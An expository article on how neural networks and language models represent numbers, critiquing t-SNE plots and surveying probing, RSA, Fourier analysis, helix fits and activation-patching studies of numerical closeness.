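In *Mahalanobis-Based Multi-Head Attention for Complex State Propagation* (August 2026), Xiaohe Li trained a network with about 119,000 parameters on nested sums and differences modulo 9. A t-SNE plot of the network's vectors for the digits 0 to 9 shows a nearly perfect circle in counting order. Li calls this one small plot strong evidence that the network has learned the cyclic structure of arithmetic modulo 9.

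The digits almost certainly didn't fall into counting order around the ring by chance. Ten points can go round a circle in 181,440 different orders, ignoring rotations and reflections, and only one of these is counting order. But a plain number line would also produce nine of the ten links between neighbours, from 0–1 to 8–9, so the only evidence that the numbers wrap round is the link between 9 and 0.

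Arithmetic modulo 9 also makes its clearest prediction about 9 and 0. They are equal modulo 9, so replacing one with the other in a sum never changes the answer modulo 9. A code that stored only remainders would give them the same vector, and the circle would have nine places, 40 degrees apart. Ten places 36 degrees apart fit a circle of period 10 better.

But this doesn't refute Li's interpretation, because the network must also copy out the whole expression after giving the answer, which requires it to distinguish 0 from 9. The symbol 9 also appears in every expression as part of "mod 9", a role no other digit has. The vectors could contain one part in which 0 and 9 coincide and another that separates them.

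The plot could not establish how close the vectors for 0 and 9 are, because t-SNE makes points on the page repel one another and, with so few points at a low perplexity, can draw even identical vectors visibly apart. Comparing the full-space distance between 0 and 9 with the distances from 0 to 1 and from 8 to 9 would be much more informative.

Li doesn't report the plot's perplexity, which matters a great deal with only ten points. Suppose the digits lay on an evenly spaced line. When t-SNE computes the probability that each digit is a neighbor of 0, the probability for 9 is less than a millionth of the probability for 1 at perplexity 3, but about 18% of it at perplexity 8. At perplexity 8, the two ends of the line therefore attract each other noticeably, and the line could bend into a horseshoe, which would differ from a ring only in the size of one gap.

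The network represents its state as a list of complex numbers, which are points in a plane, and rescales each one to length 1 after every step. Each coordinate therefore lies on a circle even before training. The paper doesn't show an untrained copy, which should have the circles without the counting order and would help separate what the network learned from what Li built in.

The network also answered only 50.3% of the test expressions correctly, averaged over three training runs, although this is well above the roughly 11% expected from guessing among nine remainders. The ring is good evidence that the network learned something about the order of the digits, but weak evidence that it learned their remainders modulo 9.

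### Running the controls

Each of these controls catches some errors and misses others.

1. Make the same plot from an untrained copy of the model, with the same architecture, tokenizer, prompts, layer and token position but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains why this is necessary. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper repeats the exercise with a randomly initialised BERT and 300 film reviews: several directions in its vectors correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. For number plots, the control matters most when numbers span several tokens, since an untrained model that reads digit by digit may already place 57 near 58. Partly trained checkpoints can then show when any further order appeared.

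2. Shuffle the number labels. t-SNE never sees the labels, so the layout stays the same and only the names of the points change. Choose a measure before looking at the plot, such as how many numbers have a consecutive number as their nearest point on the page. With random labels the expected count is 2, whether the plot contains 10 numbers or 1,000. Shuffle the labels 999 times. If no shuffle reaches the real count, the probability of so high a count by chance is about 1 in 1,000. To rule out digit count as the explanation, shuffle only among numbers of the same length. If the pattern came from a search, such as trying 48 step sizes, repeat the whole search on every shuffle.

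3. Repeat the run with different seeds and perplexities. For 100 numbers, ten random starts at each of perplexities 5, 10 and 30 give 30 plots, and one can count how often 58 is among the four points nearest to 57. The starts must be random. With a PCA start, changing the seed may change nothing, so ten identical plots would be no more convincing than one. This control exposes tears and arbitrary positions, but it does not expose exaggerated gaps, which can appear in every run. If possible, train the model again as well, since a stable plot of one model may still show an accident of its training.

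4. Put a PCA plot beside the t-SNE plot, with the share of variance on each axis. PCA can reveal an outlier that t-SNE has absorbed or a closed ring that it has torn. If t-SNE shows groups and PCA does not, plot further pairs of components before dismissing the groups.

5. Calculate how many of each number's neighbours in the full space are still its neighbours in the plot.

### The share of neighbours that survive

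This last score is the share of a point's k nearest neighbours in the full space that are also among its k nearest neighbours on the page, averaged over all points. The analyst chooses k.

Suppose the ten digits lie on a perfect circle in the full space and t-SNE tears it between 9 and 0, drawing an evenly spaced line. With k = 2:

| Digit | Two nearest in the full space | Two nearest in the plot | Share kept |
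| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 and 9 | 1 and 2 | 1/2 |
| Each of 1 to 8 | The digits on either side | The same two | 1 |
| 9 | 8 and 0 | 8 and 7 | 1/2 |

The score is (8 + ½ + ½) / 10 = 0.9, even though the plot has lost the link that closed the circle of numbers. With 100 numbers, losing that link would leave a score of 0.99.

The score also needs a baseline, because a random layout keeps about k/(n − 1) of the neighbours, which is 0.22 in this example. For their 15,500 artificial points, Kobak and Berens used k = 10 and found scores of 0.13 for t-SNE and 0.00 for PCA. The t-SNE score is low, but it is about 200 times what chance would give. For 100 numbers and the same k, chance would give 0.10, so a score of 0.13 would be only slightly better than a random layout.

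A high score shows that the plot preserves the order of neighbours in the vectors, but not that those neighbours are close in value. The score also cannot detect exaggerated gaps, since Bergam and colleagues' impostors have the same neighbours as the originals. It is most useful when read for each number separately. In the torn ring, the two digits that score ½ mark where t-SNE cut the ring. If 57 has a low score in a real plot, its distance from 58 in that plot means little.

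## Measuring numerical closeness in the full space

We can also test for closeness in value without a plot, by comparing the distances between the original vectors with the numbers themselves.

### Rank correlation and the neighbour gap

The numbers 0 to 99 form 4,950 pairs. A rank correlation compares the ranking of these pairs by the distance between their vectors with their ranking by numerical difference, |a − b|. A correlation of 1 means that vector distance always grows with numerical difference, and 0 means that the two are unrelated.

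The neighbour gap looks only at the closest vectors:

G(k) = Σ |a − b| / nk,

where n is how many numbers there are, and the sum runs over every number a and the k numbers b whose vectors are nearest to it.

With k = 2, the nearest vectors to 57 on an even line are those for 56 and 58, so its gap is 1. The average gap is 1.01, because 0 and 99 have both neighbours on the same side. If the vectors are instead grouped mainly by last digit, with only a faint number line, the nearest vectors to 57 are those for 47 and 67, and its gap is 10. Numbers below 10 or above 89 have a gap of 15, which brings the average to 11. With random vectors, the neighbours are arbitrary, so the expected gap is the average difference between two numbers in the range, (n + 1)/3, or about 33.7.

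| Vectors for about 100 consecutive numbers | Rank correlation | Neighbour gap, k = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Even line | 1 | 1.01 |
| Logarithmic line (1 to 100) | about 0.83 | about 1 |
| Tens digit only, ties broken at random | about 0.98 | about 3.7 |
| Last digit plus a faint line | about 0 | 11 |
| Random | about 0 | about 33.7 |

The tens-digit row shows the weakness of the rank correlation. Its score is almost perfect, even though all the numbers from 50 to 59 share one vector and 59 is as far from 60 as 50 is from 69. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are consecutive, so they hardly affect the score. The neighbour gap reveals this fault but does not distinguish a logarithmic line from an evenly spaced one.

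The neighbour gap can also depend on tiny differences in distance. In the earlier example that combined a line with two circles, the nearest numbers to 50 in the range 0–99 were 40 and 60, with 49 and 51 only slightly farther away. Enlarging the two-digit circle by 1% would reverse that order and cut the gap for 50 from 10 to 1. With k = 4 the gap is 5.5 either way, so it helps to report the gap for several values of k.

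The simplest check for a single number is to rank all the others by their distance from it in the full space. If 58 ranks 2nd for 57 and 12 ranks 80th, the model represents 57 as more closely related to 58 than to 12.

Tests of this kind were in use before large language models were common. *Learning Numeral Embedding* (Jiang, Nian and colleagues, 2020) applied a set devised by Naik and colleagues to the 2,342 most frequent numbers in Wikipedia. With ordinary word vectors, the number closest in value also had the closest vector only 12% of the time, and its average rank was 144. Its vector was closer than that of the number farthest away in value in 96% of cases, but closer than that of the second-nearest number in only 51%, which is about chance. Distances between these vectors could separate a number from the extremes of the range, but carried almost no information about its immediate neighbours.

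### Comparing whole tables of distances

If the distances have a low rank correlation with |a − b|, representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from brain research, can test several other patterns they might follow, using the same data. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* that RSA describes a representation by its table of pairwise distances and tests a hypothesis by comparing that table with the one the hypothesis predicts. One practical advantage, according to *Representational geometry*, is that researchers don't have to match individual coordinates between systems.

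Four hypotheses about the numbers 9, 10, 90 and 100 predict these distances:

| Pair | Value | Natural logarithm | Digit count | Spelling (edits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 and 10 | 1 | 0.11 | 1 | 2 |
| 90 and 100 | 10 | 0.11 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 and 90 | 80 | 2.20 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 and 90 | 81 | 2.30 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 and 100 | 90 | 2.30 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 and 100 | 91 | 2.41 | 2 | 3 |

The numbers 9 and 10 are ten times closer in value than 90 and 100, but the two pairs are equally close on a logarithmic scale. When the numbers are compared by their written digits, 9 is closer to 90 than to 10. The analyst correlates the distances between the model's representations of numbers with each of these three kinds of distance.

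The predictions are correlated with each other, since larger numbers tend to have more digits. A high correlation with one column may therefore be due to its correlation with another. A regression on several columns at once shows what each one adds to the others.

Significance tests also have to account for dependence between pairs. With 100 numbers, moving one vector changes 99 distances, so the 4,950 pairs are far from independent. The Mantel test handles this by shuffling the numbers' labels and rebuilding the distance table each time, instead of shuffling the pairs.

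Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, point out two limits of RSA. It gives the same score whether two sets of vectors use the same directions or one set is a rotated copy of the other. Rotation does not affect whether 57 is close to 58, but it matters when testing whether a model reuses one representation in two settings. RSA also cannot show whether two hidden states are alike only because the model is about to print the same digit. In a model that writes one digit per token, the states just before the answers 57 and 58 both lead to a 5. If the states before 58 and 59 are close but those before 59 and 60 are far apart, the next digit is a likely explanation.

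### Where closeness appears in a small model

Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, used distance tables to follow a calculation through a network trained only on arithmetic. The network had 701,000 parameters, with six encoder layers to process the problem and six decoder layers to produce the answer. It learned to add or multiply two numbers from 0 to 127, each written as seven binary digits (bits). After training on three quarters of the 16,384 possible problems, it solved almost all the rest.

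Binary numbers make it easy to distinguish similarity in spelling from similarity in value. The numbers 63 and 64 are consecutive, but their codes, 0111111 and 1000000, differ in every bit, while the codes for 0 and 64 differ in only one.

To give each input a single size, the team used the 128 problems in which both operands are the same, such as 57 + 57. These form 8,128 pairs. For each pair, they compared the distance between the network's vectors with the number of differing bits and with the difference in value. The correlations for addition were:

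| Layer | With differing bits | With difference in value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder 1 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Encoder 6 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Decoder 1 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Decoder 2 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Decoder 3 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Decoder 4 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Decoder 5 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Decoder 6 | 0.96 | 0.45 |

Vectors that reflected only the bits would score about the same as the 0.36 in the first row, because bit differences and value differences correlate at 0.34. The 0.36 is therefore not evidence that the encoder represents value.

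The network's representations reflect closeness in value in the middle of the decoder, but this fades as the network converts its result back to bits. Maltoni and Ferrara conclude that the network translates symbols into values, calculates with the values and translates the result back. A t-SNE plot of the encoder would mostly group numbers with similar bits, while a plot of decoder layer 3 would be much more likely to show a number line.

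The experiment cannot show whether layer 3 represents the operand or the total. Because both operands are equal, the total is always twice the operand, and the two give identical correlations.

The pattern was much weaker for multiplication. The correlation with the operands' values peaked at 0.65 in decoder layer 4, and the correlation with the product's value never exceeded 0.55. The team suggests that the network approximates multiplication piece by piece in different regions, which would make distances across the whole space less informative. A model with a low correlation may therefore still keep numbers in order within each region.

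The network's errors also support the idea that it works with values. When the team held out all problems with both operands between 32 and 95, accuracy on those additions fell to 93.7%, but it stayed at 100% when they held out an equally large set of problems with similar bits but scattered values. Removing the value information from the decoder's vectors left the network unable to add correctly.

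### What the distances follow in general models

Hu and colleagues, whose t-SNE plots showed the numbers 1 to 9 in order within each task, also measured similarity in the full space. They took vectors from sentences about quantities, comparisons, sums and products, and tested for three effects known from human number comparison:

- Distance effect: similarity falls as the difference between two numbers grows.
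- Size effect: at the same difference, larger numbers are more alike, so 8 and 9 are more similar than 1 and 2.
- Ratio effect: similarity falls as the ratio of the larger number to the smaller grows.

Numbers spaced evenly on a line produce the distance effect but not the size effect, whereas logarithmic spacing produces both. The distance and ratio effects fitted the results from BERT and Qwen2.5-Math almost perfectly. The size effect was stable in BERT, but in Qwen2.5-Math it appeared in "greater than" sentences and not in "smaller than" sentences. The same model can therefore have a compressed number scale in one task and no clear compression in another.

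The relations between the numbers were otherwise similar from task to task. After the team shifted, rotated and rescaled one task's vectors to match another's, the average mismatch was about 0.01, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 when the number labels were shuffled. The team left out sentences about odd, even and prime numbers, whose vectors had a different structure. The range 1 to 9 is also too short to reveal a last-digit pattern, so these results do not extend to 57 and 58.

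Cacioli's 26 numbers cover a much wider range, from 1 to 1,000. In the Llama model's best layers, the rank correlation between the model's distances and the logarithmic table was 0.93 to 0.96, against 0.51 to 0.69 for the table of plain differences. The logarithmic table had the higher correlation in every layer tested, with both cosine and Euclidean distance. The logarithm also explained far more of the variation in distance than digit count did.

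Small numbers are more common in text, so the distances might reflect frequency. Cacioli checked this with 26 nouns matched to the numbers for probability. Distances between the nouns followed their meanings and had little to do with how common the nouns were.

This is strong evidence that vector distance follows numerical size on a broad scale, but weak evidence about close neighbours, because the sample has no consecutive numbers above 10.

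Marjieh and colleagues included every number from 0 to 999, and their results clearly show the influence of spelling. They measured numerical distance as one minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger, with a small adjustment for zero. By this measure, 57 and 58 are 0.02 apart, and 57 and 12 are 0.79 apart. This measure and edit distance together explained 73% of the variation in six models' similarity ratings. Replacing the ratio-based measure with the plain difference between the numbers lowered that to 57%.

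The mixture changed with the prompt. When the team labelled the numbers as text strings, the share that edit distance explained on its own rose from 21% to 31%, and the share for numerical distance fell from 61% to 41%. Labelling them as integers had the opposite effect, though edit distance still explained 16% on its own. Even within one model, then, how close 57 is to 58 depends on the prompt.

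Spelling also affected decisions. The team asked the models, all from 2024, to replace a test tube of 785 parts per million with the more similar of two others, at 685 and 791. The right choice is 791, but 685 differs from 785 by only one digit. On problems like this, Llama-3.1-8B chose the number with the more similar spelling 37% of the time, and 47% with five-digit numbers. GPT-4o did so less than 1% of the time at either length.

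RSA can also compare two models. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found that different model families develop equivalent wave-like structures in their number embeddings. Such agreement shows that the structure is not an accident of one training run. It does not show that the models represent nearby numbers as related, because two models can agree perfectly while both place 57 closer to 67 than to 58.

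### The dispute over linear and logarithmic number lines

The titles and abstracts in this literature seem to contradict each other. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) trained linear probes on two LLaMA-2 models and Mistral 7B as the models processed addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits. The probes' predictions correlated strongly with the true values, and more flexible probes did no better. A year later, AlQuabeh and colleagues argued that models compress the spacing between numbers, roughly as on a logarithmic scale.

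Part of the conflict comes from the word "linear". Zhu, Dai and Sui's probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number, because the raw values varied too widely for a stable fit. On that scale, 12 is 3.58, 57 is 5.83 and 58 is 5.86. Their result means that a weighted sum of the model's coordinates gives the logarithm. It does not imply that the numbers are evenly spaced. Cacioli describes the study as favouring a linear target over a logarithmic one, but Zhu, Dai and Sui used the logarithm in all their experiments.

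How evenly spaced the numbers appear also depends on the method. AlQuabeh and colleagues projected hidden states onto one line and measured how much the gap grows from one power of ten to the next. The gap grows by a factor of 10 if the numbers are evenly spaced and by a factor of 1 if they are spaced logarithmically. For Mistral 7B, PCA gave a factor of 1.05, while partial least squares, which looks for directions related to the numbers' values, gave about 15, with a wide margin of error. The two figures come from different layers, but partial least squares gave the higher factor in all six models. Because it receives the values as its target, it can find a more evenly spaced direction than PCA, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most.

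Cacioli proposes a reconciliation along these lines: a whole table of distances and the accuracy of a probe measure different things. Suppose a model gives each number n from 1 to 1,000 the vector

(ln n, n/1000).

The logarithmic coordinate accounts for about 92% of the variance, so RSA would show a logarithmic scale. A linear probe could recover the exact value from the other coordinate alone, and both results would be correct.

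Cacioli's own explanation is slightly different. A logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches, so a linear probe can succeed there. If we treated the logarithmic scale between 50 and 60 as even, we would read 55 as 55.2. From 1 to 1,000 the approximation fails badly, because 32 is the midpoint of the logarithmic scale and we would read it as about 500. The explanation therefore cannot account for a linear probe that recovers plain values accurately across a wide range, but a second, evenly spaced direction could.

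Neither side's probes are precise enough to reliably distinguish 57 from 58, which requires an error below about 0.9%. Zhu, Dai and Sui's probes were within 1% of the correct value less than half the time. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, the median error for numbers in real scientific papers was 19%, which for 57 means being off by about 11.

A newer result also points to compression. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-4B compared two lengths, probes recovered the difference between them much more accurately on a logarithmic scale than on a linear one.

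Other evidence casts doubt on whether there is a single line. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, took numbers from ordinary web text and grouped them by order of magnitude. In two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B, probes partly recovered the order of magnitude, with a best R² of 0.54 to 0.69 on new examples. But it took four or five principal components to cover 90% of the variance among the groups' average vectors, and PCA showed no clear order. Some of the difference may arise because Cacioli placed every number in the same few sentences, while web text mixes dates, prices and page numbers.

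Distances in the full space also include differences along directions that a task may not need. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The hidden states for the numbers lay on a curve, but the model's choice depended largely on their positions along a single direction. Two numbers could be far apart on the curve because of their last digits and still be close along the direction the model uses to compare them.

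## Finding the number code and testing whether the model uses it

Distances between vectors show how a model arranges numbers, but they don't establish whether it stores exact values or uses the arrangement to calculate.

Suppose a model represented each number from 0 to 999 as a vector with a 1 in that number's own coordinate and 0 in all the others. Every pair of vectors would be equally far apart, so 57 would be no closer to 58 than to 12. But a weighted sum of the coordinates, with weights 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 999, would recover every number exactly.

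A model can also represent numbers in order along a line but fail to use that representation. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* reports a test in which open models had to pick the larger of two numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. In Mistral 7B, a linear probe recovered the logarithm of numbers in both notations with an R² above 0.998. Another probe predicted which number was larger from the final hidden state with 96% accuracy. But the model almost always answered with the second number, so it was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. It did not have this problem when both numbers were in the same notation, so it may well use the representation for other questions.

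Researchers therefore look for the code with probes or Fourier analysis, then change the vectors and check whether the output changes as predicted.

### Probing for a single value

In the example with one coordinate per number, a probe trained without 57 would learn no weight for 57's coordinate, so it could not read 57. With real embeddings, a linear probe with 4,096 weights can match any 1,000 values exactly, even if the vectors are random. Only accurate predictions for numbers left out of the probe's training show that the vectors share a pattern.

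Linear probes trained by Zhu, Dai and Sui predicted logarithms that correlated strongly with the true ones, but predictions based only on digit count would have done so too. The operands had 2 to 10 digits, with each length equally common, so digit count alone explains about 99% of the variation in the logarithm. At layer 0 of LLaMA-2-7B, the predictions formed bands that followed the digit count, but by layer 10 they followed the values closely.

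To check that the probes detected more than the number of digits, the team trained others to predict a random number with as many digits as the operands. Those probes did consistently worse. But the original probes were still too imprecise to recover exact values. Mistral 7B adds most four-digit numbers correctly, so it must have a more exact code than the one these probes found.

### Probing for digits and waves

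Levy and Geva looked for that code in the digits. For a digit t, their circular probe learns two weighted sums of the hidden state that should equal

cos(2πt/10) and sin(2πt/10).

The two sums give a point in a plane, and its angle gives the digit. One probe per digit recovers the whole number. The team trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on 200 others. In Mistral 7B, the probes recovered every digit of 92% of the test numbers, averaged over the layers from 3 onwards, about the same as in Llama 3 8B. They made no mistakes in Mistral's best layer.

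The same method can be applied to digits in any base, which serves as a control. If the hidden states held only an exact value, digits in base 7 might be as readable as digits in base 10, but accuracy in most other bases stayed below about 20%. Higher accuracy in base 10 is natural for Mistral, which reads numbers one digit at a time. Llama 3 has a single token for 375, so it must have learned from text that this token contains a 3, a 7 and a 5. Without further training, the probes also read up to 69% of the number words from "zero" to "fifty" in Llama.

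Kadlčík and colleagues probed input embeddings, where a model has only one vector for 57. A probe must therefore recognise 57 without ever having seen an example of it. Their sinusoidal probe makes this possible by giving every candidate number n a score,

score(n) = (W_in x) · (W_out s(n)).

Here x is the embedding, and s(n) is a fixed list of sines and cosines for n. The two learned matrices, W_in and W_out, map the embedding and these waves into the same small space. The target for 57 comes from the same waves as every other number's target, so the probe can learn the waves from the other numbers and then identify 57.

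The team divided the numbers from 0 to 999 into 20 parts and tested on each part in turn. They compared the sinusoidal probe with linear, logarithmic and binary-digit probes. The sinusoidal probe consistently did best, and its accuracy fell to zero on random vectors and shuffled embeddings. Much of the imprecision in earlier studies therefore probably came from the kind of probe, not from the models.

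Near-perfect probe accuracy doesn't show whether the model represents 57 and 58 as related. This kind of probe can read a number from waves even when adding 1 shifts their phase by a large angle, as in the modular arithmetic networks whose circles place consecutive numbers far apart.

Unlike the other models, OLMo 2 32B has no clear wave pattern in its embeddings, yet it gets only 0.05% of additions wrong, compared with 0.24% for Llama 3 8B, which has a clear pattern. Waves in the embeddings are therefore not necessary for good arithmetic. OLMo may use a different code, or its early layers may build the waves from irregular embeddings. Kantamneni and Tegmark found some support for the second explanation in GPT-J, where a wave-based description worked much better just after the first layer than at the embeddings. Nobody seems to have run the same check on OLMo 2 32B.

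### Waves in the answers of GPT-2-XL

A Fourier transform finds waves without a trained probe. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of numbers up to 260 and applied the transform to its answers. They multiplied the output of each attention and MLP module by the output weights to get the module's contribution to the score of every possible answer from 0 to 520.

For 15 + 93 = 108, some modules raised the scores of all numbers near 108. Others raised the scores of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a given number. The MLP in layer 33, for example, favoured even numbers. Across the test set, the short waves that stood out had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For 15 + 93, the five strongest waves, counting both long and short, were enough to single out 108.

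The team then removed waves from the module outputs. Waves with a period above roughly 10, which cover gradual changes with size, count as "long", and all others count as "short".

| Modules filtered | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The unfiltered model was 99.7% accurate. With long waves filtered out of the MLPs, its wrong answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. With short waves filtered out of attention, its errors were smaller than 6.

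This is some of the most direct evidence that the model uses closeness in value when it adds. The long waves place the answer in roughly the right range, and the short ones determine which number within that range. But the experiment concerns the scores of possible answers, so it does not show that the model uses the distance between the input vectors for 57 and 58.

Zhou and colleagues also published a t-SNE plot of GPT-2's number embeddings, coloured using k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups. They chose ten groups, so that number is not a finding. Numbers of similar size were grouped together, and multiples of 10 stood apart from other numbers. They report no other patterns from the plot, but a Fourier transform of GPT-2-XL's embeddings also revealed waves with periods of 2, 2.5 and 5.

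### One helix, several pictures

Kantamneni and Tegmark combined a line and waves in a single formula. They model the hidden state for a number a as

helix(a) = C × B(a),

where B(a) is a list of nine values: a itself, and then cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a matrix that turns these nine values into a vector as long as the hidden state. With one period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, like a spring. With four, it describes a line that winds round four circles at once.

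To find C, they first reduced the hidden states to 100 coordinates with PCA. They then used linear regression to find the matrix that best reproduced those coordinates from B(a), and converted the result back to the full space. They chose periods 2, 5 and 10 based on a Fourier transform of GPT-J's hidden states, and added period 100 because its wave was also strong and because people write numbers in base 10.

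The same helix looks very different depending on which of its directions we plot:

| Directions plotted | Shape for 0 to 99 | Position of 58 relative to 57 | Position of 12 relative to 57 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear part | A line | 1 step away | 45 steps away |
| Period 100 | A ring of 100 places | 3.6° away | 162° away |
| Period 10 | A ring of ten clumps | 36° away | 180° away |
| Period 5 | A ring of five clumps | 72° away | Same place |
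| Period 2 | Two clumps | In the other clump | In the other clump |

On the circle of period 5, the number 57 shares a point with 12 but not with 58. Someone who saw only that projection would give the opposite of the correct answer to the report's opening question.

The largest parts of the helix have the most influence on a t-SNE plot because they contribute most to the distances between numbers. In GPT-J, circles with longer periods tend to be larger, which favours grouping numbers by closeness in value.

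The line and the largest circle are hard to tell apart for numbers from 0 to 99. Over that range, the sine wave of period 100 has a correlation of −0.78 with the number itself, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's directions for the two were unusually similar. Much of the order in a plot that looks like a number line could therefore come from the circle.

They also tested whether the ring of period 100 could place numbers left out of the fit. They fitted it to GPT-J's hidden states without any number ending in 3, then projected 3, 13, 23 and so on up to 93 onto it. Each landed roughly in the right place, with 93, for instance, falling between 89 and 95. On this ring, at least, GPT-J places numbers near those close to them in value.

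### Testing the helix with activation patching

Activation patching copies a vector from one run of a model into another. Suppose GPT-J processes 57 + 12 and we save its hidden state at 57. It then processes 30 + 12, but we replace the hidden state at 30 with the saved one. If that vector contains the information the model uses to add, the score for 69 should rise.

Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the saved vector with the helix's approximation of it and averaged the rise in score over 100 pairs of problems. They compared the helix with the original vector and three other approximations: the first nine principal components, the circles without the line, and a polynomial with nine powers of a. For each task, the table shows each approximation's largest rise at any layer as a share of the largest rise from the original vector.

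| Task | Helix | Circles only | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, remainder dropped | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| x − a = 0, find x | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix achieves 86% of the effect of the original vector and the polynomial only 37%. A polynomial with nine powers can follow a line or one slow wave closely, but it cannot follow waves of period 2, 5 or 10 across 100 numbers. The gap suggests that addition depends heavily on these short waves, where how close two numbers are has little to do with how close they are in size. Removing the line from the helix causes a much smaller drop, though the circle of period 100 still separates large numbers from small ones.

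For division by 5, however, the polynomial does as well as the helix. This makes sense because 55 to 59 all give the same answer, so a number's rough size is nearly enough. The kind of closeness a model uses can therefore depend on the operation.

Several controls support the result for addition. The helix still did better than the principal components when the team fitted it to 80% of the numbers and patched with the remaining 20%. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect. Removing the helix's directions from the hidden state hurt addition about as much as removing the whole state. On the last three tasks in the table, however, the principal components did better than the helix, so GPT-J's number vectors probably contain some structure that the formula doesn't capture.

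The models also represent the answer, a + b, as a helix. At some layers, nine values computed from a + b described the hidden state at the equals sign better than 27 principal components did. The fit was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, which may use additional methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models combine angles using the same trigonometric identities as small networks trained on modular arithmetic, but they could not isolate that step.

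They also tried addition with only a straight line, to see why a model would need circles. They fitted a line to the first 50 principal components of GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997. Adding positions on that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of the sums below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% right. Over this range, an R² of 0.997 still means a typical error of about 1.6, and rounding to the correct whole number requires an error below 0.5. A plot of such a line would look neatly ordered even though the line is too imprecise for exact addition.

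### Changing the number inside the model

Patching replaces a number's vector with another number's vector. A more demanding test is to edit one feature of the vector and predict the model's new answer.

Levy and Geva did this with their digit circles. Flipping the sign of both coordinates on a circle rotates it by 180 degrees, which moves the digit five places, so a 7 becomes a 2. If Llama 3 8B uses the circle for tens, flipping those coordinates in the vector for 375 should make the model treat the number as 325. They gave the model prompts such as "375 + 0 =", made the change at layer 3, and repeated this for every digit of every number from 0 to 999.

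The model gave exactly the predicted number in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. In about half the cases, the answer was close to the prediction, for example with the changed digit off by one. Replacing the number with a random one would succeed 0.1% of the time, and aiming for a specific number by making a change along a linear probe's direction succeeded less than 1% of the time.

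The digit circles therefore influence the answer, but most of the edits missed their exact target. The model may also store the number in other ways, or some information may have moved to other positions before layer 3. The team also multiplied the reversed part by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number, so the edited states may be unlike any that occur in normal use.

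Zhu, Dai and Sui pushed hidden states along the direction that their probe associated with larger values:

h′ = h + 2d,

where d has length 1. When they did this in layers 14 to 19 of Mistral 7B, the answer increased in 73% of the tests, far more often than when they pushed the state along its own direction. In one example, 2936 + 3519 went from 6455 to 12515. Any larger answer counted as a success, so the result shows that the direction influences size but not that it sets a precise value.

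Another of their experiments found a value that the model held but apparently did not use. Mistral reads 5678 as four separate digits, and probes on eight-digit numbers could read the value so far at every digit. At the third digit of 5678, that value would be 567. The team replaced the hidden state at this digit with the one from the third digit of 9999. If the model used the value so far, this should have turned 567 into 999. Instead, the answer to 5678 + 1234 changed from 6912 to 6932, which is the sum of 5698 and 1234, so only the digit itself had an effect.

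Kadlčík and colleagues used their probe to repair the embeddings of four numbers that it misread in Llama 3 1B (0, 4, 977 and 999). They adjusted these embeddings until the probe read them correctly, without changing the rest of the model. Errors in additions involving the four numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and errors in multiplications fell from 8.5% to 7.7%.

This experiment is small, covering only four numbers. Testing an equally large change in a random direction would help confirm that the wave pattern itself caused the improvement. The model's original mistakes give mixed support. Of the four numbers, only 4 was within the range of the operands in the team's main addition test. It would appear in about 0.4% of those sums by chance, but sums with a misread operand made up 4.6% of the errors. In subtraction, where three of the four numbers could appear, problems with a misread operand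 made up 0.4% of the errors, slightly less than expected by chance.

### Errors that are close in digits

A model's mistakes are evidence about its number code, and we can study them without access to its vectors. If the model stored numbers on a slightly noisy line, an error of 1 should be more common than an error of 100.

Levy and Geva tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, and that digit was often not the last.

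They also asked the model to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in a single digit. If the model represented numbers as noisy positions on a number line, 121 and 921 should be easier to compare than 121 and 122. But a larger difference in value gave the model no advantage. It was wrong 8% of the time when the hundreds differed, 3% when the tens differed and 6% when the units differed.

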